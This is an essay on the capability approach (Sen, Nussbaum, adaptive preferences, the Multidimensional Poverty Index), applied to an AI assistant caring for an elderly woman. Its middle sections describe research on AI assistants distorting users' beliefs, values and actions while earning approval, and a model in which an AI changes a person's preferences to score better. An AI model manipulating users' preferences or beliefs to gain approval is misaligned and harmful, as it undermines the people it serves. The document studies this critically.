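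In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. One of her examples is a group of malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not protest about it. After a consciousness-raising programme, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, but they were also much less content, so the programme had made things worse if judged by their satisfaction.

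A defender of preferences can reply that perhaps the women had wanted clean water all along and kept quiet because they didn't know that anyone might supply it. In that case, the programme gave them information, and there was nothing wrong with their preferences. The disagreement makes a practical difference only if some women learn all the relevant facts and still don't want the water.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes challenges premise 2 in *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people report good lives, and others often dismiss these reports as adaptation, as one might dismiss the cheerfulness of Sen's person A. Barnes objects that this dismissal assumes what it is supposed to prove. People adjust to all sorts of circumstances, and we treat the adjustment as a distortion only when we have already decided that the circumstances are bad. By the same reasoning, someone who thought it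 bad to be gay could dismiss gay people's reports of good lives.

This seems right wherever the only evidence of deprivation is an observer's opinion. It has less force against claims about hunger, which we can check separately using body weight and death rates. Asha's case falls between the two. We can measure how far she walks, but we can't tell from that whether walking less has made her life worse.

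Serene Khader accepts that some preferences are adaptive but worries about how development workers use the label. A woman who eats last so that her children can eat may be making the best bargain open to her, and calling her preference adaptive treats a shortage of food as a fault in her thinking. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader reserves the term for preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably change under better ones. Even when a preference seems to fit this definition, Khader wants outsiders to treat their suspicion as a reason to talk with the person, and to recognize that they may have misunderstood.

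An assistant could follow that advice by offering Asha a month's trial of R. If she agreed, the trial would also test whether her interest in going out comes back. But she might refuse. The Pomona notes point out that capability theorists avoid paternalism by leaving people free to decline an option, and that people with distorted preferences will then base their decision on those preferences. Adaptation can also be a problem for capability theories themselves. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* observes that the problem returns for any version that ends up defining wellbeing by what people desire.

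### Approval in conversations with Claude

An AI assistant that learns from users' ratings may be one of the circumstances its users adjust to, unlike the surveyors at Singur, who had not caused the widows' poor health.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for related harms in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. An AI creates that potential when, for example, it confirms a delusion, tells a user whether her partner is a bad person, or writes every message she sends him.

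One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a validation test, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
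| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any type, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any type, software development | Under 1% |

These rates are low, but if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

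To see whether users approved of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whichever type of distortion was involved. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values, which the researchers attribute to the regret that often identified these cases. Approval was thus low only when users noticed the harm. Sen's argument implies the same pattern for deprivation, although there the cause is lowered expectations rather than false beliefs.

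The study's test did not support the inference that training on approval makes models more disempowering. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. They then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples. If the reward model had favoured disempowerment, the share of disempowering answers among those picked would have risen as the samples grew. The share stayed roughly level, so this reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

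The study also can't show that Claude changed anyone's preferences, because it analyzed each conversation separately, with no record of what people valued before or afterwards. Each thumbs up applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but this could reflect new models, different users or a greater willingness to confide in an AI.

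Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment would also miss much of what concerned Sen. They hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values. By that standard, Asha would not be disempowered if she understood her situation and sincerely preferred to stay indoors, even if years of being housebound had produced that preference.

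### Objectives for people who change

Micah Carroll and colleagues model how AI systems can change people's preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function R(s, a) stays fixed whatever the system does. They add a term θ for the person's current preferences, so that the reward becomes R_θ(s, a), and let the AI's actions affect the next θ as well as the next state s. Designers then have to decide which θ to use when scoring the AI's actions.

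Suppose Asha's assistant can either leave her to cook for herself for three months or take over her cooking. She now rates cooking for herself at 6 points a month and having the assistant cook at 2. But after one month of having the assistant cook, her tastes would change, and she would rate that arrangement at 9 and cooking for herself at 4.

| Preferences used for scoring | Leave things alone | Take over the cooking |
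|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Those she has each month | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 |
| Those she would have after a takeover | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |

The assistant makes no mistake about Asha in any row, but it takes over in two of them because changing her is an effective way to score well. According to *Constructive Alignment*'s summary of work by Carroll and colleagues, existing methods implicitly choose which of a person's preferences to favour. Systems that learn from demonstrations favour the person's early preferences, RLHF favours the judgements they make after interacting with the system, and recommender systems favour whatever engages them at the moment.

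Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, under which an AI may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. The rule forbids the takeover, because by Asha's starting preferences it scores 6 and inaction scores 18. Inaction always passes, and *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. The rule would also block plan R because of her present ranking, even though she might later be glad of the plan.

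*Constructive Alignment* takes it for granted that AI systems will influence what people want and tries to set limits on how. The system pursues its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

- Coherence: it should not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments.
- Endorsement: she should approve of the course of events when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence: it may change her preferences only so far and so fast.
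- Epistemic integrity: it should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- Empowerment: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Epistemic integrity offers one way to deal with resignation. If Asha wrongly believes that she is too old to get stronger, correcting her might change her ranking without anyone overruling it. Endorsement is weaker than it looks, because the Asha who has come to enjoy the takeover would endorse it. The limit on influence has to prevent that, and it has this form:

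d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ B

Here dₜ is the distance at time t between the preferences she is expected to have with the AI and those she would have under some baseline, and B is the total distance allowed. A second limit caps each dₜ separately.

Suppose Asha's interest in going out would stay at 4 without an assistant. Plan R would raise it to 5, 6 and then 7, which gives distances of 1, 2 and 3 from that baseline and a total of 6. An assistant that made staying in more and more comfortable might lower it to 3, 2 and then 1, for the same total. If B is 5, the constraint forbids both plans, and if B is 6, it allows both. The constraint limits how much she changes, whether she recovers or declines.

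*Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect structural harm, giving discrimination, addiction and violence as examples. It suggests that an educational AI system might instead be compared with a human tutor. The paper reports no experiments and leaves the distance measure, the size of B and the choice of baseline to later work.

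Changing the baseline can reverse the result. If we compare the assistant with a good physiotherapist, under whose care Asha's interest would rise to 5, 6 and 7, then plan R uses none of the allowance. Leaving her alone uses 6, which exceeds B = 5, so the constraint forbids it. To choose between these baselines, a designer has to decide whether Asha ought to be able to get out.

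## Functionings, capabilities and the conversion of resources

Sen distinguishes between having a resource, being able to do something with it (a capability) and actually doing it (a functioning). A bus pass won't get Asha to the shops if she can't climb onto the bus, and even if she can, she may decide to stay at home.

### From a resource to a capability set

Sen gave the model its mathematical form in 1985. As Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, present it, there are four steps:

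1. A person has a bundle of resources, x, such as a week's food.
2. The bundle has characteristics, c(x). Food supplies energy and gives a host something to serve. These characteristics are the same whoever owns the food.
3. The person uses the bundle in some way, f, which she picks from the set F of ways open to her. She might eat all the food or share it.
4. The result is a list of functionings, b = f(c(x)).

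If the bundle stays fixed and only her way of using it varies, we get every list of functionings she could achieve with that bundle:

P(x) = {f(c(x)) : f in F}

Usually she can also obtain other bundles, by buying, swapping or borrowing. If X is the set of bundles within her reach, her capability set is:

Q = {f(c(x)) : f in F and x in X}

So Q contains every combination of functionings that she could reach through some choice of resources and some way of using them.

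Sen describes a man who eats more than a poorer neighbour but is worse nourished, because he has a fast metabolism and a parasite. In a similar case with invented numbers, Ben and Mira each get food containing 3,200 calories a day, and each must absorb 2,000 to be well nourished. Each can eat all of it or serve 1,000 calories' worth to friends. Ben absorbs everything he eats, but Mira has a parasite and absorbs only two-thirds.

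| | Keeps all the food | Shares it with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Absorbs 3,200: well nourished, no guests | Absorbs 2,200: well nourished, has guests |
| Mira | Absorbs 2,133: well nourished, no guests | Absorbs 1,467: undernourished, has guests |

If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, with nourishment first and guests second, Ben's set is {(1, 0), (1, 1)} and Mira's is {(1, 0), (0, 1)}. Mira can eat properly or have friends to dinner, but not both. This is why a capability set contains combinations and not separate abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent who could take a job that pays for the family's food or stay at home to look after the children. An evaluator who checked each opportunity separately would find both open and miss that the parent can't do both.

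Suppose Mira can swap 200 calories of her daily food for a drug that cures the parasite. She can then serve 1,000 of the remaining 3,000 calories and absorb the other 2,000, so her capability set now includes (1, 1). If no chemist near her stocks the drug, the set doesn't include (1, 1), even if she has a legal right to buy the drug. Similarly, people who live 200 kilometres from the polling station and have no transport may have the right to vote without being able to.

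### Conversion factors

Ben and Mira have the same food but different capability sets because they differ in a conversion factor, a condition that affects how much functioning a person gets from a resource. Capability theorists usually sort these factors into three groups. How far a bicycle improves someone's mobility depends on her fitness and whether she has learned to ride (personal factors), on whether local custom allows women to cycle (a social factor) and on the state of the roads (an environmental factor).

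Because of social factors, the same functioning can require more resources in one place than in another. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that a day labourer in the Europe of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Sen concluded that poverty can be relative in terms of goods and still absolute in terms of capabilities, since people in different societies may need very different clothes to be equally able to appear in public without shame.

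If people converted income into functionings at roughly the same rate, income would be a good enough measure and the model would add little. *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (Robeyns 2017) cites a study by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi that tested this with Chilean household data. Income alone did not significantly predict shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition, and its role depended on other characteristics of the person, the household and the region. The study measured achieved functionings, so it doesn't directly show what the families could have done, but it suggests that income is a poor guide to either.

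*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) adapts Sen's model to AI. It writes b = f(x; s, c), where s stands for the conditions of the society a person lives in and c now stands for her characteristics. An AI system counts as one of the resources in x if she can obtain it. In one of the paper's examples, a two-storey house gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs but stops doing so as she weakens with age, although the house hasn't changed.

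In these terms, plan D mainly gives Asha a new resource, an assistant that cooks and shops. Plan R also adds some resources, such as the kitchen aids, but much of its effect comes from changing what she can do with things she already has, including her legs and the pavement outside. If the company behind the assistant closed down, Asha would almost immediately lose what D had given her, but she would keep the strength gained under R as long as she stayed active.

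### Asha's capability sets

Let K, D and R now stand for the lives that the three plans make possible. If Asha is free to decline help, her sets are:

| Plan | Capability set | What she would choose |
|---|---|---|
| K | {K} | K |
| D | {D, K} | K |
| R | {R, K} | K |

She ranks K first, so she would live the same life, with the same functionings, under all three plans. Her capability sets would differ, because D and R each add an option to {K}. An AI that aimed at the best functionings would have to overrule her, as we saw earlier, but one that aimed at capability could make R available and accept her refusal. It could not tell from the sets alone whether to offer D or R, because neither {D, K} nor {R, K} contains the other.

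This result depends heavily on her being able to decline. Suppose she accepts D for a year and gets out of practice at cooking, or the assistant's maker removes the setting that lets her do her own shopping. K may then be out of reach, shrinking her set to {D}, even if the company still calls the service optional.

### Fasting and starving

On Sen's view, giving Asha an option can matter even if she will turn it down. His best-known argument for this compares two equally undernourished people. One is starving because she is too poor to buy food. The other is fasting for religious reasons and could eat at any time.

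If two people are equally undernourished but one has more options, an evaluator who looked only at nourishment would judge them equally badly off. One who looked only at their capability sets would see the difference in options but wouldn't know that the person with more options was going hungry. Basu and López-Calva therefore say that we ideally want to know both the set of options a person had and the one she chose.

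Sen suggests that we can also build the alternatives into the description of the functioning itself. He calls the result a "refined" functioning. We can write it as a pair, (x, S), where x is the life someone leads and S is the set she chose it from:

- Starving is (hungry, {hungry}).
- Fasting is (hungry, {hungry, well fed}).

If choosing counts as a functioning, fasting is a different achievement from starving, because the person who fasts is also choosing. Basu and López-Calva point out that choosing is an unusual functioning. Nourishment can have its own score, but choosing depends on all the other functionings available, so they represent it by the set of those functionings because a single number is not enough.

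Refined functionings also let us describe a loss that ordinary functionings leave out. Suppose someone can live in any of four ways, A, B, C or D, and picks A. If the other three then become unavailable, she still lives as she wanted to, but Sen thinks we can reasonably say that she has lost something. Similarly, Asha's life under plan K is (K, {K}), but if she turns down R it is (K, {R, K}). Someone who thinks only the life she leads matters will say these are equally good. Describing her life with these pairs doesn't refute that view, because they record the alternatives but not how much they are worth.

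### Wellbeing and agency

Asha may also have goals that have little to do with how well her own life goes, which is why Sen separates wellbeing from agency. Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, argues that neither can absorb the other. He then divides each into what a person achieves and what she is free to achieve, which gives the four-part grid described in Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development*. For Asha it might look like this:

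| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | How well she eats, gets about and has company | The range of such lives open to her |
| Agency | Whether she succeeds in sparing her daughter worry | Which of her goals she could bring about |

A person's wellbeing and her success in pursuing her own goals can move in opposite directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice, which means travelling to dangerous places without a steady income. Her wellbeing falls, but she is doing what she set out to do.

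Helping someone else isn't always a sacrifice, though. Sen distinguishes sympathy, where another person's trouble makes us worse off, from commitment, where we act for someone else even though we don't gain from it overall. If her daughter's worry makes Asha miserable, preventing it is partly good for Asha. If she would prevent it even if doing so left her worse off overall, her choice of K expresses her agency, and an assistant that improved her nourishment against her will would defeat one of her goals. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so the assistant would have to ask her which one applies.

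The capability sets above cover only the top row of the grid, because they list nourishment, mobility and company. An assistant could expand those sets without helping Asha with anything she wanted to do for other people.

### Benefits that nobody chooses

When a government eradicates malaria from a region, the people living there benefit without doing anything. Most of them never chose to be free of malaria, and they don't gain an extra option, since they can no longer choose to live in a malarial area. It is therefore unclear why eradication should count as increasing anyone's capability.

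The philosopher G. A. Cohen used benefits of this general kind to argue against Sen. Cohen agreed that something important lies between having goods and getting satisfaction from them, such as how well nourished a person is by her food. But Sen had introduced capability both as what goods do for people and as what people are able to do, and Cohen argued that these are different. A good can benefit someone who does nothing with it, and even when she has to eat the food or put on the coat, what it does for her differs from what she does with it. Being well nourished is a state, not an ability, so in Cohen's view "capability" was the wrong name for much of what Sen had discovered.

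Sen answers that freedom depends on the quality of our options as well as their number. Suppose a villager can live as a farmer with malaria or as a teacher with malaria. After malaria is eradicated, she can live as a healthy farmer or a healthy teacher. She still has two options, but both are better. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, Sen holds that this improvement increases her effective freedom to live a valuable life. He also appeals to what people would choose if they could. Hardly anyone would choose to have malaria, so eradicating it lets people live more nearly as they would choose, no matter who eradicates it.

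This reply gives the right result about malaria, but it uses "freedom" for a benefit that the villager doesn't control. Olsaretti (2005) describes Cohen's criticism as a dilemma. Either Sen's idea of freedom is too broad, or Sen has to hold the implausible view, which Cohen called "athletic", that only what we achieve for ourselves makes our lives better. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, defends the emphasis on control by limiting it to public policy. Passive benefits may well be part of a good life, but Begon argues that a just distributive policy should aim to give people control.

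The ambiguity matters more for an AI objective than in a philosophical discussion. Suppose Asha's assistant adds vitamins to everything it orders for her without telling her, which raises her nourishment by one point in every life open to her. Her capability has increased in Sen's broad sense, but she has no more control over her diet than before, and she knows less about what she is eating. A designer who used a single score for "capability" would reward this in the same way as teaching her to cook, so it seems safer to record what the system does for her separately from what it lets her decide.

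### People who cannot choose

Babies can't choose to be well nourished, and people with advanced dementia or serious brain damage may have lost the ability to make such choices. We still think that families and governments should see that they are fed and kept healthy, and putting food within an infant's reach is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that functionings are especially relevant for people who can't make these choices.

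Few people lose every ability to choose at once. If Asha developed dementia, she might still know whether she wanted visitors long after she could no longer manage her own medicines. An assistant that switched completely from capabilities to functionings on the day of her diagnosis would take away decisions she could still make. It would do better to switch one decision at a time, although it would have to judge her competence each time and might get it wrong.

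### Options that depend on other people

So far we have treated a person's capability set as if it were hers alone. Basu and López-Calva show why this can be misleading. At a cocktail party with ten chairs and a hundred guests, most people prefer to stand, and one chair stays empty all evening. Every guest seems free to sit down. In a train carriage with ten seats and a hundred passengers, one seat also stays empty, but because everyone is too polite to take it. An observer would see the same behaviour in both places, yet the passengers do not all seem free to sit, because many of them want the seat.

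The same problem arises within families. Two parents may each be able to take a demanding job as long as the other stays at home with the baby. If we list the job in both capability sets, we count twice an opportunity that only one parent can use. Separate AI assistants could make this mistake on a larger scale. If forty of Asha's neighbours rely on a single wheelchair taxi, each neighbour's assistant might report that its client can get to the hospital at ten o'clock.

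Other people can also change what someone is able to obtain in the first place. Basu and López-Calva present a model, based on work by the economist Anthony Atkinson, in which a bicycle lets villagers travel to better-paid work and raises their earnings by a fraction h. Someone who earns m will therefore pay up to hm for one. Earnings are spread evenly up to a maximum of w, each bicycle costs k to make, and a single seller charges everyone the same price. The most profitable price is:

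p = (hw + k) / 2

Suppose that h is 20%, earnings are spread evenly from 100 to 200 and a bicycle costs 10 to make. The seller charges 25, so only people who earn at least 125 buy one. The poorest quarter go without, although a bicycle would be worth at least 20 to each of them, twice what it costs to make. If the top of the range rises to 300, with earnings still evenly spread, the price rises to 35 and the cut-off to 175. A villager who earns 150 then loses access to a bicycle, and with it the better-paid work, although nothing about her has changed.

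Basu and López-Calva think that such cases make capabilities much harder to use in judging whole societies, and that evaluators may have to rely on achieved functionings for now. Functionings avoid the double counting, because no more people can have actually sat down than there were seats.

### Choosing between functionings and capabilities

According to Robeyns, every capability theory has to choose whether to focus on functionings, capabilities or a mixture, and no single choice suits them all. Sen and Nussbaum mostly favour capabilities because they don't want to impose one way of living on everybody. Some philosophers add that once people have the same real opportunities, they should take responsibility for what they do with them. Both arguments assume that people are able to choose and that their options are really open to them.

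For an assistant like Asha's, that suggests generally aiming at capabilities, but at functionings where she can't decide for herself. Even where capability is the target, designers will need to use functionings as evidence, because they are much easier to observe. Suppose an assistant serves a thousand housebound people and reports that a life like R is open to all of them, but none of them ever goes out. It is more likely that the exercises don't work, or that the assistant made the offer only once, in a message nobody read, than that they all prefer to stay at home.

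This check is much weaker with only one client. If Asha turns down R, an assistant that aims at capability has succeeded as long as R was really open to her, even if her refusal reflects an adaptive preference.

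## How capabilities are selected and weighted

The table for Asha covers nourishment, mobility and company. We could have added her privacy, her garden or her say in local politics, and any of these might have changed which plan looks best. Anyone who judges lives by capabilities has to decide which ones count and how much each matters. Nussbaum proposes a list of ten. Sen declines to give a fixed list and wants people to settle the question through public discussion.

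### Nussbaum's list and its thresholds

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and asks what a person must be able to do and be in order to have one. Slightly shortened, her answer is:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: having good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from violence, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
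4. Senses, imagination and thought: using them with the help of an adequate education and under the protection of free expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger.
6. Practical reason: forming a view of what is good and planning one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with other people and having their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
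9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, owning property and seeking work on equal terms.

Each capability has a threshold, and a society falls short of justice if it leaves any citizen below any of them. If cᵢⱼ is person i's level of capability j and tⱼ is the threshold, the test is:

cᵢⱼ ≥ tⱼ for every person i and every capability j

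In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) applies the thresholds to "combined" capabilities, meaning a person's developed abilities together with conditions that let her use them. Someone who has learned to argue about politics but faces arrest for doing so falls below the threshold. Nussbaum also holds that the ten capabilities differ in kind, so better health can't make up for missing political rights. A poor government may have to address one shortfall before another, but the people who wait still suffer an injustice.

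Nussbaum designed this test for governments, but we can apply it to Asha. Plan D gives her (9, 3, 3) for nourishment, mobility and company, and plan R gives her (7, 7, 6). If every threshold is 5, R passes and D fails on mobility and company, so we can choose between them without any weights. If every threshold is 3, both plans pass, and so does leaving things as they are. If the threshold is 8 for nourishment and 5 for the others, both plans fail, and we can't use the test to decide which failure is worse.

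A lot therefore depends on who sets the levels. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, Nussbaum (2014) leaves this to each nation's democratic process but wants the levels to be demanding. Her example is India, which made schooling an enforceable right in 2010 although many of its schools were in miserable condition. Kerala and Tamil Nadu had already come close to enrolling every child of primary age, which showed that other states could do it. India's Supreme Court had also ordered schools to serve a midday meal with specified amounts of calories and protein.

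Nussbaum's main argument for her list is that it fits our firmest moral judgements, such as that rape violates a person's dignity. Her secondary argument appeals to what people would want if their desires were informed. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, she counts desires as informed only if they form under conditions in which people are treated with dignity. Such desires are weak evidence for a list that is itself founded on dignity.

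Nussbaum also expects her list of ten capabilities to win what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons. The Amish think it wrong to take part in politics, yet Nussbaum says they support other citizens' right to vote. The example shows that people can endorse a capability they never intend to use, but it doesn't show that people of every outlook would endorse all ten.

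### Sen's reasons for leaving the list open

Sen uses lists himself. In 1989 the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him to help design the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries by health, education and income. They kept the list very short because they wanted a basic measure they could calculate from existing statistics. But in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) opposes a single list that theorists fix for every purpose and for all time. Leaving a capability off such a list gives it a weight of zero in every evaluation.

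The capabilities that matter most can change with circumstances. Sen thinks it was reasonable for India to concentrate on elementary education and basic health when it became independent in 1947, without worrying much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Since the spread of the internet, that ability has become important to all Indians. Public argument can also reveal capabilities that people had overlooked. Sen credits feminist economists with showing the importance of being free from fixed family roles.

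The same goes for weights. Suppose we score Asha's plans by multiplying each functioning by a weight and adding up. D gives her 2 points more nourishment than R, and R gives her 4 points more mobility and 3 more company, so D wins only if:

2 × (weight of nourishment) > 4 × (weight of mobility) + 3 × (weight of company)

With equal weights, R scores 7 and D scores 2. With weights of 8, 1 and 1, D scores 16 and R still scores 7. Those weights might suit someone close to starvation, but they seem less suitable for Asha, who already eats fairly well.

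Sen also rejects strict priority rules, under which the smallest gain in one capability outweighs any gain in another. If nourishment had strict priority, D would rank above R even if it improved her diet by only a hundredth of a point. He regards the need to argue about weights as a strength of the approach. Measuring people's advantage by income also requires weights, but these are market prices, which few people notice they have accepted as weights.

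Even a complete list of capabilities with agreed weights would not account for whether people are treated fairly. Women tend to live longer than men who get the same medical care, so someone who cared only about equalising the capability to live long could argue for giving women less care. Sen thinks this would be unfair to women, and that capabilities alone can't explain why, because the unfairness lies in how the health service treats them.

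### Paternalism and emptiness

Critics of Nussbaum's list, including Sen, David Crocker and Ingrid Robeyns, object that it leaves too little room for democratic deliberation. Nussbaum replies that she keeps the items abstract so that each country can work out the details, and that she offers the list as a basis for persuasion, with sanctions only for the gravest crimes. Above all, she holds that governments must provide each capability and let people decide whether to use it. For example, a woman who believes in secluding women can support the list for everyone and still stay at home herself.

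Nussbaum makes a few exceptions. Governments may require children to go to school, because adults need what they learn there. Governments also may not make respect optional, for example by giving every citizen a penny and humiliating those who decline to pay it back.

Nussbaum has changed her mind about some details. In 2003 she thought that Germany could reasonably restrict speech more than the United States. After campaigns in India against books about Hinduism, she concluded that such exceptions invite abuse and that every country should protect speech to a high and nearly uniform standard. This change supports her claim that her list of capabilities is open to revision. It also illustrates what Sen had in mind, since experience and argument changed her view of what a capability required.

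Nussbaum mainly objects that Sen's general commitment to freedom is too vague to guide anyone. A factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to breathe clean air, and in many countries the law has left husbands free to force sex on their wives. Nussbaum reports that in a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered by comparing freedom to male strength, which is good in itself although men can use it to beat women. She replied that some freedoms are unjust by definition, so a society has to say which freedoms matter before anyone can judge whether it is just. She also thinks Sen would have to say a nation was wrong if it decided that girls didn't need schooling, and that this would commit him to the view that some capabilities matter whatever a nation decides.

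Sen can answer the last point, because his idea of public reasoning requires a claim to survive open and informed discussion that includes dissidents and people abroad. The support of a government or majority isn't enough. Denying girls an education would probably not survive such discussion. But these conditions are also value judgements. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before any deliberation has endorsed it, so his procedure isn't neutral between views of the good life. That seems correct, though valuing open discussion is a much smaller commitment than endorsing a list of ten capabilities.

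Sen usually describes capabilities as freedoms to do and be what people "have reason to value". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three readings of this phrase, set out by Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko. On the first, mobility counts for Asha if she has thought about it and concluded that it is valuable. On the second, it counts if she would conclude this after proper reflection or discussion. On the third, it counts because it is valuable, even if she would never agree. Saying only that an assistant should expand the capabilities Asha has reason to value therefore leaves open whether it should defer to her or overrule her.

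Sen and Nussbaum disagree partly because they have different aims. Nussbaum wants to say what a constitution should guarantee, which requires a definite list, while Sen mainly wants to compare how well people are doing. He calls her list extremely useful for specifying minimal rights. Both would let a designer write a list for a particular system, as long as people could challenge it. Until someone revises the list, though, the system gives no direct weight to anything the designer left out.

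### Counting deprivations

Sen has never explained in detail how a public should choose its list of capabilities, so people who measure them have had to find their own methods. The philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov counts at least 14 in the literature, from using whatever data exist to holding public deliberations.

The best-known tool for measuring poverty in this way is the Alkire–Foster method, named after the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. OPHI, the Oxford research centre that Alkire directs, describes it as a counting method grounded in Sen's approach. It has three steps:

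1. Set a cutoff for each indicator, below which a household counts as deprived.
2. Give each indicator a weight, and add up the weights of the indicators in which the household is deprived.
3. Set a cutoff for the total, at or above which the household counts as poor.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses this method. It has ten indicators in three groups and counts a household as poor if its weighted deprivations add up to at least one-third. The table applies the index's current cutoffs, slightly simplified, to three invented households.

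| Indicator | Deprived if | Weight | Mensah | Bello | Okoro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | A child or an adult under 70 is undernourished | 3/18 | Yes | – | – |
| Child mortality | A child has died in the past five years | 3/18 | – | – | – |
| Years of schooling | Nobody old enough has completed six years | 3/18 | – | Yes | – |
| School attendance | A school-aged child is not attending | 3/18 | Yes | – | – |
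| Cooking fuel | The family cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanitation | The toilet is inadequate or shared | 1/18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drinking water | Safe water is unavailable or a 30-minute round trip away | 1/18 | – | – | Yes |
| Electricity | There is none | 1/18 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Housing | The floor, roof or walls are of poor materials | 1/18 | – | – | Yes |
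| Assets | The family owns very few durable goods | 1/18 | – | – | Yes |
| **Total** | | | **9/18** | **5/18** | **6/18** |
| **Poor?** | | | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

Suppose a fourth family of the same size has no deprivations. The share of people who are poor, H, is then 50%. The average total among the poor, A, is the average of 9/18 and 6/18, or about 0.42. The index multiplies the two:

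MPI = H × A = 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21

If the Mensahs' well dried up, their total would rise to 10/18 and the index to 0.22. A simple headcount would not show this change, because the number of poor people would stay the same. The index leaves out the Bellos' three deprivations because they add up to just under one-third. Nussbaum considers even a single shortfall in a central capability an injustice, which corresponds to setting the final cutoff as low as possible, so that all three families would count as deprived.

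Researchers at OPHI and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) chose the indicators, mostly from what household surveys in many countries already recorded. They also chose the weights, giving a third each to health, education and living standards and dividing each third equally among its indicators. These weights reflect a moral judgement, since a child's death counts as much as lacking electricity, clean fuel and a decent toilet combined. If health had half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the Okoros' total would fall to a quarter and they would no longer count as poor.

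UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries and counts 1.2 billion of their 6.3 billion people as poor, or 18.9%. That is 51.5 million more than in the previous update, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). *Beyond a single metric* (Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague, 2026) reports that 971 million people in those countries live on less than $3 a day. Measuring poverty by a list of deprivations instead of income therefore raises the total by more than 200 million.

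The index measures achieved functionings and possessions, so it can't distinguish fasting from starving. Its cutoffs also create some gaps. The nutrition indicator has an age limit of 70, so it wouldn't capture Asha's hunger if she lived alone.

### Asking people what they are able to do

ICECAP-A is a questionnaire that asks about capability directly. Health economists use it to judge treatments and social care whose benefits go beyond better health. To develop it, Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast interviewed 36 adults in the United Kingdom about what mattered in their lives, as they describe in *Development of a self-report measure of capability wellbeing for adults* (2012). From the answers they drew five attributes:

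| Attribute | What someone at the top level can do | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Feel settled and secure in all areas of life | 22% |
| Attachment | Have a lot of love, friendship and support | 22% |
| Autonomy | Be completely independent | 18% |
| Achievement | Achieve and progress in all aspects of life | 18% |
| Enjoyment | Have a lot of enjoyment and pleasure | 18% |

Each of the five attributes has four levels, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. The scoring system assigns each set a number from 0 (no capability on any attribute) to 1 (full capability on all five).

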